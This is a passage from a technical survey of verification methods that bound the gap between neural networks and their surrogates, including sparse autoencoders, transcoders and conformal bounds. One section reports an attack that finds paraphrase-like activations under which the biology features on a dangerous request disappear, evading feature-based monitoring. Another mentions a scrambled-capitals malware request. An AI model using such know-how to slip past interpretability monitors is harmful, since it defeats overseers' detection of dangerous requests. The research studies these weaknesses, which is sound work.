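| Particle physics, confidence-based | 1,600 | 77 | 18 (α,β-CROWN) | 325 |

Many of the unproved cases were false. In the first row, for example, VeryDiff found counterexamples for 153 of the 156 unproved cases. The median speedup was above 10 in eight of the nine comparisons on ε-equivalence, some of which were with weaker tools.

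The speedups cover only cases that both tools solved, and all the tools ran on a single processor thread. The speedup of 517 is probably too high, because α,β-CROWN was set to spend 80% of its time refining its bounds on the digit networks. The number of proofs is a better measure, and VeryDiff clearly proved more. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on the digit networks, 110 against VeryDiff's 62.

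The largest networks had three layers of 1,024 neurons, or 3,072 in total, which is the number in a single MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. The particle-physics networks had at most 160 hidden neurons. Teuber, Kern and colleagues also note that none of the available equivalence tools has a principled argument that its proofs still hold under floating-point rounding.

### Proving that the answers match

A bound of 1 on every score guarantees the same digit only where one network's top score leads by more than 2. A verifier can instead try to prove top-1 equivalence directly, without this condition, but using differential zonotopes to do so makes the results slightly worse. On one set of digit networks, VeryDiff proved 885 cases with the differential zonotope and 895 without it.

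A difference bound alone can't prove top-1 equivalence, because top-1 equivalence assumes no margin in the first network. Suppose the first network ranks A above B, and the bound allows A's lead to be up to 0.2 smaller in the second network. We know only that A's lead in the first network is at least 0, so in the second it could be −0.2, which would put B ahead. Even a very small bound has this problem, and computing it takes time that VeryDiff could have spent splitting the input region more finely.

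Teuber, Kern and colleagues therefore propose a confidence-based version. Whenever the first network gives some answer a probability of at least κ, the second must give the same answer. Every other answer then has a probability of at most 1 − κ in the first network, so the top answer's score leads by at least ln(κ/(1 − κ)). This is 2.2 for κ = 0.9 and 4.6 for κ = 0.99. If the lead always differs by less than this between the two networks, the second gives the same answer whenever the first is that confident.

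This also improves on the softmax approximation that Athavale and colleagues used. With ten classes and a confidence threshold of 99%, their proof may also have to cover inputs on which the network's true confidence is only about 48%. Requiring a lead of 4.6 instead excludes every input with a confidence below about 92%. For two classes, the condition is exact.

The particle-physics networks sort the debris from collisions into five classes. VeryDiff found counterexamples for 1,427 of the 1,600 cases, unsurprisingly, since pruning had cut some networks' accuracy from about 75% to below 50%. It proved equivalence in 77 of the other 173. For one network with two layers of 20 neurons, VeryDiff proved equivalence at 90% confidence in 300 seconds. Without the differential zonotope, it had covered only 19% of the input region after 10 minutes.

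Confidence-based equivalence between a surrogate and a dense model could use the dense model's confidence. If a verifier has proved that the surrogate never gives a particular answer on the domain, the equivalence would imply that the dense model never gives that answer there with a confidence of κ or more. Users could tell from the dense model's output alone whether the guarantee applies. The guarantee would not cover less confident answers, which may need it most.

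### When the weights do not match

All these gains depend on the term (w₁ − w₂) in the affine rule being small. If the weights are unrelated, this term can be as large as the activations, even when the two networks compute the same function. Suppose one network adds the neurons max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the other has the same neurons in the opposite order. The outputs are identical, but comparing the neurons position by position gives differences of x and −x. Any approximation error in these differences carries over to the output.

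In tests on networks that classify grains of rice, differential zonotopes gave a median speedup of more than 100-fold when the weight differences added up to less than 20, and the speedup shrank as the differences grew. ReluDiff showed the same pattern in the earlier experiments from 2021. It was fast when the weights differed by about 0.00009 on average, but slow or unable to finish when retraining had raised the average difference to about 0.48.

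A proof of closeness can still succeed after some retraining. Teuber, Kern and colleagues removed 21% or 51% of the weights from digit-recognition networks, then trained the networks further to recover accuracy. VeryDiff still proved 484 cases with differential zonotopes, compared with 106 without them. Differential zonotopes helped less on networks with four hidden layers than on those with two.

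The sparse models of Gao and colleagues are a much worse fit. They come from separate training runs, so neither their weights nor their neurons correspond to the dense model's. Even pruning the dense model directly would not help at their level of sparsity, because if only 1 weight in 1,000 is kept, w₁ − w₂ is almost the entire dense weight matrix.

Distillation does not make the student's hidden neurons correspond to the teacher's either. The 2021 paper uses its tool, NNEquiv, to compare several student-teacher pairs without relying on similar weights. NNEquiv divides the input region into pieces on which each ReLU stays either on or off. Both networks are linear within each piece, so it can compute the largest difference between their outputs exactly. To save time, it approximates some ReLUs and divides further only where necessary.

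NNEquiv proved that smaller students of two ACAS Xu networks keep every output within 0.05 of the teacher's, taking 85 and 109 seconds. It also proved top-1 equivalence for four pairs of networks on 8-by-8-pixel digit images, taking between 13 seconds and 12 minutes. For a larger digit pair it proved ε-equivalence, but only with ε = 15, so the margin argument would need the top output to lead by more than 30.

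Teuber and colleagues trained these pairs so that they would likely agree on part of the input space, and chose the size of each region to be difficult but manageable for the exact version of their method. The results show that two networks with different structures can be proved close, but they are far from a proof for an ordinary distilled model. In the later VeryDiff tests, which used 784-pixel images and a two-minute limit, NNEquiv proved none of the 701 digit cases.

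### Newer tools

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar methods to two runs of one network, to prove that similar inputs always produce similar outputs. When the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the problem according to whether the difference between a neuron's two values is positive or negative. In tests on ACAS Xu and small image classifiers, it solved more cases than methods that split on the individual values. But both runs use the same weights, so the (w₁ − w₂) term, which is the main obstacle for surrogates, is always zero.

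Equivalence checkers also exist for large language models, but they test whether two networks perform the same computation rather than whether their outputs are close. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) does this for implementations of a model in different software frameworks. Related tools apply rewrite rules to the networks' operations, so they don't have to bound the values those operations produce. A surrogate and a dense model perform different computations that happen to give similar results, so no sequence of these rules would turn one into the other.

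### Reusing parts of a proof

A verifier that has proved a property of one network can sometimes prove the same property of a similar network more quickly. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) does this with templates. A template is a region of activations at a middle layer, chosen so that the rest of the original network satisfies the property for every activation in the region.

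For a quantized or pruned copy, their tool adjusts the template and runs the verifier on the copy's later layers to check that the template still works. It then runs each input region through the copy's earlier layers. If the activations all lie inside the template, the proof for that region is complete. Otherwise, the verifier continues to the output as usual.

This saves time because many input regions can share one template. For example, proving that an attacker cannot change a digit's label by altering any 2-by-2 patch involves 729 regions per image. The median speedup was 1.55 for quantized networks and 1.48 for pruned ones. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) achieved a further 1.3-fold speedup on average, partly by skipping templates where they were unlikely to help.

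Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, verify a new network by reusing the cases into which a verifier divided the problem for the old one. The verifier must still recompute the bounds for every final case with the new network's weights. In their small example, a proof from scratch takes nine rounds of computing bounds. Starting from the old proof's final cases takes five, and dropping splits that had helped little reduces this to three. Typical speedups were 2.4 times on image classifiers and 3.8 times on ACAS Xu.

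Both methods require the two networks to have the same architecture. More importantly, neither transfers a guarantee in the sense needed for surrogate models. The old proof helps guide the search for a new one, but the verifier must still process every layer of the new network to produce a complete proof about it. If a dense model is too large to verify, a proof about its surrogate would not make it verifiable.

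*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* comes closer to a real transfer. It covers classifiers that take a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input and whose robustness is certified by random sampling. After quantizing or pruning such a classifier, one can reuse the original's certificate and add a small number of new samples from the modified network. This was up to 4.1 times as fast as certifying from scratch, but the resulting guarantee holds only with high probability.

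## Bounding the error inside a transformer

The verifiers in the previous section use only a network's weights, without any knowledge of how the network does its task, and they can handle only a few thousand neurons. Understanding how a transformer gets its answers may let people prove things about it with far less computation.

### Turning an interpretation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on transformers small enough to check completely. Each has a single attention head and no MLP, reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and is trained to output the largest. They trained 151 of these models from different random starts. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

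The interpretation is that, at the last position, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. In the list 12, 40, 5, 37, the 40 therefore gets about 41 times as much attention as the 37, and the model outputs 40.

To turn an interpretation of a model into a proof about its accuracy, Gross and colleagues write a program that calculates a number from the model's weights. They prove that this number never exceeds the model's accuracy, whatever the weights are. The interpretation guides the program's design, but the proof does not assume it is correct. Where the interpretation leaves something out, the program uses the values that would reduce accuracy most, which they call a pessimal ablation. A wrong interpretation therefore gives a bound that is low but still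 valid.

The longest proof runs the model on every input and doesn't use the interpretation. A much shorter one uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. For the list 12, 40, 5, 37, the program checks lists that have the same maximum, the same last number and at most one other distinct number, such as 12, 40, 12, 37 and 5, 40, 5, 37. Gross and colleagues prove that a model that gets all of these right must also get the original list right. Even shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by grouping all the numbers well below the maximum and using the worst case for the group.

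| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, average over 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Lump small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Lump small numbers together and simplify the attention scores further | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loosens the bound by less than 5 percentage points. Reducing the operations by another factor of 16 loosens the bound by a further 25 percentage points.

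The averaging trick recovers some of the precision lost when a proof bounds two related quantities separately. Suppose a score is f + g, and both terms depend on a number y. When y = 1, f is 10 and g lies between −11 and −9, with an average of −10. When y = 2, f is 0 and g lies between −1 and 1, with an average of 0. The score is never below −1, but adding the lowest f (0) to the lowest g (−11) gives a bound of −11. If we first move the average of g for each y into f, the new f is always 0 and the rest of g is at least −1, so the bound becomes exactly −1. This change alone doubled the accuracy that Gross and colleagues could prove.

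### Structureless errors

The interpretation implies that the attention score depends almost entirely on the number receiving the attention. In the matrix of scores for all pairs of numbers, one component follows this pattern and is about 620 times as large as the next. Replacing the matrix with this component causes little error. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds tended to be tighter for models that fit the pattern better.

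But the matrix is a product of several smaller ones, and calculating that product takes much of the time that a short proof is supposed to save. Simplifying each factor and bounding the remainders would take less computation. The remainders look like noise, and unless we know how they combine, the bound has to cover the worst case. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error and proved nothing useful about accuracy.

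Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors, and it also arises when we multiply Lipschitz constants over layers. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, in which case better interpretability would not help. This problem seems to be the most serious obstacle to the approach, since it appeared even in a model with one layer and no MLP.

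### Proofs about other toy models

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) construct an explicit surrogate in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their networks take two permutations of five objects and output the permutation that results from combining them. There are 120 permutations, so 14,400 possible inputs. A program uses the weights and an interpretation of them to construct the surrogate, an idealised network that follows the interpretation exactly. The program then counts the inputs on which the margin argument shows that the real network must also be right.

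The idealised network is symmetric, so it has the same lead on every input and only needs to be run once. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.2 seconds for trying every input. It established an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 trained networks, and nothing for most of the others. Of the 100 networks, 45 had weights that visibly departed from Wu and colleagues' interpretation. The average accuracy bound for the other 55 was 91.7%.

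They also tried an earlier interpretation of the same kind of network, which gave a bound of 0% for all 100. The idealised networks still had positive leads, but the error bounds were larger. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strong evidence against the earlier interpretation, because their way of turning it into a proof may have been too pessimistic. A good bound is more informative. This task had already raised the problem of judging between rival explanations, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs a promising way to do so.

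Neither of these tasks needed an explanation of a transformer's MLP. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, provided one for transformers that add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 59. They found that the 512 MLP neurons approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. For a frequency k and a candidate answer c, the exact area is

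⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

which is largest when c is the correct answer.

Yip and colleagues bound the error for all inputs at once by using the fact that the curve's slope never exceeds 2. Within a rectangle, the curve's height can therefore differ from the rectangle's by at most twice the distance from the point where the neuron samples the curve. Calculating the bound takes time proportional to the number of neurons. For the model's four main frequencies, the bound is 48% to 70% of the typical area, while trying every input shows that the actual error is 3% to 5%. The sum is too large where rectangles overlap and too small where there are gaps. These errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues know of no computationally efficient way to include that in the proof.

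All these proofs required people to work out an interpretation by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate one automatically from a crosscoder, a network that learns one sparse list of features and uses it to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The proof bounds the reconstruction error one layer at a time, using the recurrence from the earlier discussion of depth. The new error at each layer depends on how features interact. If a single feature determined each neuron's value, a proof could examine features one by one instead of in combination.

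In a crosscoder for a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the largest feature at a neuron accounted for 30% of the total on average. A training penalty on the other features raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. With a stronger penalty, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of what the full reconstruction achieved in the layer tested, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The error bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model.

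### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers who study large language models have mostly given up on describing a whole layer by hand. They instead train replacement layers, which re-express it in features. A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations h and tries to return the same list:

SAE(h) = W_dec φ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ h.

The encoder matrix W_enc turns h into a much longer list of features. For the smallest GPT-2 model, a typical autoencoder goes from 768 channels to 24,576 features. The function φ then sets most of these features to zero. It may be ReLU, TopK (which keeps only the k largest features), or JumpReLU (which removes every feature below a learned threshold). The decoder W_dec adds up the directions of the remaining features.

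A transcoder has the same form, with its own weights, but imitates a computation:

TC(h) = W_dec φ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(h).

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders for circuit analysis in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024). An autoencoder's feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes it hard to trace through an MLP. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP itself.

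In both cases, people interpret an input by looking at which features are active. A language model usually labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. These labels describe the replacement layer, and whether they also describe the dense model depends on how small the error in the "≈" approximation is.

### Exact on one prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced every MLP in a language model at once. Their cross-layer transcoder lets a feature that reads from one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a_j is the list of active features at layer j, the reconstructed output of the MLP at layer l is

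ŷ_l = W_dec(1→l) a₁ + W_dec(2→l) a₂ + … + W_dec(l→l) a_l.

This replacement model leaves the attention layers unchanged. With 10 million features, it chose the same most likely next token as the original 18-layer model on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. This excludes the easiest predictions and the original's mistakes, so the rate on ordinary text could be quite different. Reconstruction errors can also compound, because each transcoder layer receives activations that earlier replacements have distorted.

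For that reason, Ameisen and colleagues usually study a corrected version, the local replacement model. They run the original model on one prompt and record the error y_l − ŷ_l at every layer and token. They add these errors back as constants and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes this correction as preserving the original MLP outputs. On that prompt, all the corrected model's output scores exactly match the original's.

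The correction is valid only for that prompt. Suppose an MLP output is 5.0 and the transcoder gives 4.2, so the recorded error is 0.8. On another prompt, the true output might be 3.0 and the transcoder's 3.5. Adding 0.8 gives 4.3, which is further from the true output than the uncorrected 3.5. A proof that uses the local replacement model as a surrogate therefore covers only one prompt, and one could run the dense model on that prompt instead.

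Ameisen and colleagues also tested how closely the two models match near the prompt by making the same small change to the activations in both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that a cross-layer transcoder can also replace a chain of steps with a shortcut.

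In the resulting diagrams of the computation, the recorded errors appear as nodes that influence other nodes but have no inputs or interpretation. On many prompts, they are tolerable. But when Ameisen and colleagues tried a request for password-stealing malware in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features related to refusal later on, but not what had activated them. A safety analysis would most need explanations for this kind of unusual, adversarial input.

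### Searching for the worst paraphrase

Error nodes record the gap on a given input but don't bound it on other inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound the gap over a continuous region around a prompt, using the kind of sound verification they had earlier applied to small image networks.

The analysis begins with an attack that takes a target word with many meanings from each sentence and paraphrases the sentence in three ways: replacing one earlier word with a synonym, replacing all the earlier content words with synonyms, or having a language model rephrase the sentence. The activations at the target word define a region. The attack then searches this region for the point where the 20 strongest features differ most from those on the original sentence.

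The table gives the average overlap across layers, measured by the Jaccard index. This is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one list, so two lists of 20 with 10 features in common score 0.33.

| Model | Replacement layer | One synonym | All synonyms | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
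| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

In the worst layer for GPT-2's autoencoder, the overlap after rephrasing was 0.05, which corresponds to about 2 shared features out of 20.

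One example gives Gemma 2 2B the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." At the word "culture", four of the eight strongest features concern biology. Ladner and Althoff form a region from minor changes, such as replacing "someone" with "somebody", and find a point in it where all four are gone. Anyone monitoring those features for dangerous biology requests would see nothing suspicious.

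These results are less alarming than they seem because the search moves freely among activation vectors, and there may be no sentence that produces the vector it finds. Replacing "someone" with "somebody" does not necessarily hide the biology features on its own. A proof that also covers vectors no sentence can produce still applies to real paraphrases, as long as the region it covers contains them.

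### δ-equivalence

Stable features would not be enough either. Ladner and Althoff point out that a replacement layer could show the same harmless features on every input, perhaps because of large biases. Its overlap would be perfect, and it would reveal nothing about the model. So they also require the replacement layer to match the dense computation. For a region H of activations, a replacement layer is δ-equivalent to the model if, for every h in H,

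‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for an autoencoder, or ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for a transcoder.

The symbol ‖·‖∞ means the largest error in any channel. This is the ε-equivalence of the previous section applied to a single layer.

The region should ideally come from the input text. For each word, one method forms the convex hull of the embeddings (the starting activations) of the word and its synonyms, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The full input set contains every combination of one point from each word's hull. Ten words with five options each make almost 10 million sentences, but only 50 embeddings are needed to define the hulls.

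Carrying this set through a whole model currently makes it far too large, so they replace it with a box at each layer. They run the paraphrases through the dense model and record the lowest and highest value of every channel at the target word, and these ranges define the box.

A verifier then has to bound the difference between the dense layer and its replacement everywhere in the box. Ladner and Althoff combine the two into one difference network and cancel the parts the two have in common, as in differential verification.

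For example, suppose a single channel h lies between 0 and 1 and the autoencoder returns 1.1·max(0, h − 0.2). Replacing the ReLU with a straight line and an error range gives an output of 0.88h − 0.176, plus something between 0 and 0.176. Subtracting this output from h leaves 0.12h plus something between 0 and 0.176, which is at most 0.296.

The true maximum is 0.2, at h = 0.2. An attacker who tried only h = 0, 0.5 and 1 would find at most 0.17. We would then know that the smallest valid δ lies between 0.17 and 0.296. Ladner and Althoff report their results as intervals of this kind.

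For GPT-2, the straight lines make it possible to combine the encoder, the 24,576 features and the decoder into one 768-by-768 matrix plus error ranges. This takes about 32 times less computation than following every feature through the layer. The steps added to the verifier were checked with the proof assistant Lean. The median time per sentence and layer was about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

The search for the upper bound usually starts with the verifier trying to prove δ = 100. If the verifier succeeds, the search halves δ, and if it fails or runs out of time, the search doubles δ. Once there is one value that works and one that doesn't, the search tries their geometric mean and repeats, up to 12 attempts in all. The lower bound comes from a separate attack, which searches the box for the largest error it can find.

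### What the certificates cover

Ladner and Althoff applied this to 200 test sentences from Wikipedia. In an early layer of GPT-2, the autoencoder's certified error is typically below 1. The paraphrases change the model's activations there by about as much, so the error may be as large as the effect an analyst wants to study. Transcoders generally have larger errors, as expected, since they have to reproduce a computation instead of copying their input.

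The errors grow so large in later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features still allow a meaningful interpretation. The errors found by attack also rise, so looser bounds from the verifier don't explain all of the growth. But δ measures absolute error, so if activations are larger in later layers, δ would rise somewhat even if the relative error stayed the same.

The method also works on much larger models than those in the previous section, because it analyzes one layer at a time. For the autoencoder at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, which has 131,072 features, the median error is between 0.055 and 0.225 with one synonym and between 0.187 and 1.935 with rephrased sentences. The second interval is wide because TopK is hard to approximate. Over the larger boxes for rephrased sentences, the verifier could not determine whether TopK would keep a given feature among its 32 for almost all features.

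Each certificate covers one replacement layer at one word of one sentence. It proves that the layer's error stays below δ for every activation vector in the box, including vectors that no text produces. It does not apply to other sentences, or to a new paraphrase whose activations fall outside the box. It also does not bound the error in the model's final output or show that the feature labels are correct. Ladner and Althoff add that a replacement layer may lack a feature for something unsafe, which would then go unnoticed even if the other features were stable.

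### Training for smaller bounds

Autoencoders are normally trained to reconstruct accurately on ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with an extra penalty on the size of the error set that the verifier computes over a region. This reduced the certified error by roughly 90%. The retrained autoencoder was also sparser, with an average of 13.9 active features instead of 74.4.

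A 90% reduction still leaves a large error. The median certified bound after retraining was about 50, while the median radius of the boxes was only 0.69, and returning the midpoint of a box would give an error of at most its radius. However, the measure takes the worst of 768 channels, so one badly reconstructed channel can make the bound high.

Retraining also made the autoencoder worse at the centre of the region. Ladner and Althoff repeated the test with boxes of fixed size around each sentence's activations:

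| Radius of box | Median certified error, original autoencoder | Median certified error, retrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

The original autoencoder has the better bound in the smallest boxes, but it loses this advantage as the boxes grow because its error bound rises much faster. The figures in the last row are coarse because the search makes only 12 attempts, and they are far too large to support any interpretation.

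The same calculations give the lowest and highest possible values of each feature over the box. A feature is certain to remain among the strongest 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. Even after retraining, only 2 or 3 of the original 20 met this condition.

Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to the dense model. GPT-2 changes its predicted next token on 21% of the paraphrases that replace a single word, and when the model's computation changes, a faithful replacement layer should show different features. This is reasonable but probably doesn't explain everything. The prediction stays the same on the other 79%, and the test assumes every competing feature is at its strongest, even if no single point in the box makes them all that strong at once. The true number of stable features could be well above 3.

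### Chaining the layers

The boxes for later layers come from sampled paraphrases, so nothing guarantees that they contain every activation the input set could produce. Ladner and Althoff propose to close this gap by treating each block of the model (an attention layer and an MLP) separately and linking the results. If F_k is the computation of block k and H_k its input box, they require

F_k(H_k) ⊆ H_{k+1} for every k,

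where the first box contains the full set of synonym embeddings. A verifier over-approximates the left-hand side and checks that the result fits inside the next box. If every link holds, no input in the original set can lead to activations outside any of the boxes, and all the single-layer certificates apply to it. No verifier ever has to process more than one block at a time.

The links do not currently hold. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the input boxes are about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff suggest giving the verifier more time, enlarging the next box, or retraining blocks of the model so that their outputs vary less. Tightening one block would also make the task easier at later blocks.

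Enlarging the boxes seems to loosen the error bound considerably. In the table above, increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the retrained autoencoder's certified error by about 190. A larger input box also produces a larger output set, which the next box must contain. Retraining the dense model avoids this, but the guarantee would then apply to a different model, and its developers would have to check that it had kept its abilities.

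Even a complete chain would bound each replacement layer's error only on the dense model's own activations. When all the replacement layers run together, as in Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model, errors from earlier layers carry into later ones. To cover that case, the boxes would need extra room for those errors, and the verifier would have to show that the replacement blocks' outputs also stay inside the boxes.

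## Estimating the gap from samples

When no verifier can bound the distance between a surrogate and a dense model, researchers can still measure it on sample inputs. Some use a sound verifier on the surrogate and estimate statistically how much the dense model differs from it. This only requires running the dense model, so it works even when that model is far too large to verify, but the result holds with some probability rather than on every input.

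### The rank rule

The statistical half usually relies on conformal prediction, which turns a sample of past errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose we run both models on k inputs and record the error on each. We choose an acceptable failure rate α, sort these calibration errors from smallest to largest, and take the one with rank

r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If a new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, its error is no larger than this one with probability at least 1 − α.

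The rule works because nothing distinguishes the new input from the others. If we sorted all k + 1 errors, the new one would be equally likely to land in any position, so it would be among the first r with probability r/(k + 1). This requires independent inputs, but no assumptions about the models or how the errors are distributed.

For α = 0.05 and 19 errors, r is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the bound is the largest error. With 18 errors, r is 18.05 rounded up to 19, but there is no 19th error, so the only valid bound is infinity. A finite bound therefore requires at least 19 errors. With 60 errors, r is 58, so the bound stays the same however large the top two errors are.

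In general, for a failure rate of α, the number of samples k must be at least 1/α − 1. A failure rate of one in a million therefore requires 999,999 samples, and the bound is the largest error among them.

The probability 1 − α is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 60 errors, about 42% of samples produce a bound that covers less than 95% of new inputs, and about 5% produce one that covers less than 90%. Being confident in the bound from one particular sample requires more data. For example, 99.7% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million requires about 5.8 million sampled inputs.

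### Verifying a camera-based controller

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, use this rule to verify controllers that act on camera images. (The title refers to the gap between thousands of pixels and a few physical quantities, and the method has no learned bridges.) Each controller receives a 64-by-64-pixel image and a velocity, and has 10 or 12 convolutional layers. No available tool can verify it together with the system it controls, partly because nobody has a usable formula for how the images change as the system moves. The method has five steps:

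1. Geng and colleagues run the image controller from sampled starting states, recording the physical state and the action at every step. They then train small controllers, each with two layers of 20 neurons, to choose the same actions from the physical state alone. The training also lowers each small controller's Lipschitz constant, which makes tight verification easier.
2. A verifier called POLAR computes an over-approximation of the states that the system can reach under a small controller at each time step. The sequence of these sets is the reachable tube.
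3. For each part of the starting region, they run both controllers from 60 random starting states and apply the rank rule to the gap between them. The trajectory-based gap is the largest distance between the two systems' physical states at any time step. The action-based gap is the largest difference between the two controllers' actions.
4. They inflate the tube. With the trajectory-based bound, they push the boundary of every set outwards by that amount. With the action-based bound, they widen the range of possible actions at every step and recompute where the system could go.
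5. If the inflated tube ends inside the goal set, they declare the starting states safe. Where simulations succeed but the proof fails, they divide the region further, retrain the small controllers and repeat the process.

They tested the method on three standard control problems: bringing a pendulum upright, driving a weak car up a hill, and balancing a pole on a cart. To judge the results, they divided the starting states into small cells, simulated ten runs from each, and counted a cell as truly safe if all ten ended in the goal set. The table gives the share of truly safe cells that each method verified with α = 0.05 and several small controllers. The second column shows the results of applying conformal prediction directly to the image controller, without a surrogate.

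| System | Conformal prediction alone | Trajectory-based | Action-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 65.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Mountain car | 46.9% | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| Cartpole | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.4% |

Between 97.9% and 100% of the cells that these methods declared safe were also safe in the simulation test.

Trajectory-based inflation verified more cells on every system. It uses the observed distance between the two systems' trajectories, whereas action-based inflation allows for the largest disagreement at every step, in the worst direction, and the effects accumulate. The difference was greatest with a single small controller, when the trajectory-based method verified 46.6% of the safe pendulum cells and the action-based method verified 6.0%.

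The method also assumes that a given physical state always produces the same image. When Geng and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the pendulum's state before generating each image, the trajectory-based figure fell from 79.4% to 52.7%, but the safe verdicts remained accurate.

### One starting state or all of them

Geng and colleagues claim more than the rank rule supports. In their theorem, they state that, with probability at least 1 − α, the inflated tube contains the image controller's reachable tube, meaning every state it can reach from any starting state in the region. The rank rule covers only one starting state drawn at random. To extend it to all starting states, they assert in their proof that if each trajectory meets the confidence level, the set of all trajectories does too.

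That doesn't follow. Suppose the two systems stay within 0.01 of each other from 97% of the starting states, but from the other 3% the image controller loses control and ends up far outside the tube. With 60 samples, the bound is the third-largest gap. About 73% of the time, at most two samples come from that 3%, so the bound is 0.01 or less and the inflated tube doesn't contain the trajectories from those states. The theorem guarantees containment at least 95% of the time, but here it would hold only about 27% of the time.

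We can still conclude the weaker statement that a trajectory from a randomly drawn starting state stays inside the inflated tube with probability at least 1 − α. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) gives a guarantee of this form, using small neural networks as surrogates for simulated physical systems.

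The two statements also combine differently across regions. The pendulum test has 64 regions, each with its own bound. If a random start in each region has a 95% chance of staying inside the tube, so does a random start from the whole set. But even if the theorem held in each region, 64 independent bounds that each hold 95% of the time would all hold only about 4% of the time. To ensure a 95% chance that all of them hold by adding up the failure rates, each region would need α = 0.05/64, which takes at least 1,279 samples instead of 60.

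The accurate safe verdicts suggest that large regions of bad starting states were rare in these three systems, but ten simulated runs per cell could easily miss small ones. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that sampling weakens the exhaustive guarantees of formal verification. They suggest that a solver might close the gap by comparing the two networks exhaustively. Such a comparison would bring back the size limits that sampling was meant to avoid.

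### Bounding many outputs at once

A trajectory or an image consists of many numbers, and a useful bound has to cover all of them together. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh simulate a quadcopter whose state has 12 numbers at each of 100 time steps. Bounding the 1,200 errors separately and adding up the failure rates, as an earlier method did, would require at least 24 million calibration trajectories for a 99.99% guarantee. They instead scale the errors and record only the largest one in each trajectory. The rank rule then applies to a single number per trajectory, so about 10,000 trajectories are enough.

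*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. Its networks for medical images and street scenes have 5 million to 66 million parameters. One, BiSeNet, outputs about 8.3 million scores per image. α,β-CROWN and another standard verifier ran out of memory on the three networks they were tested on, while the sampling method took an average of 6 to 18 minutes on the same three.

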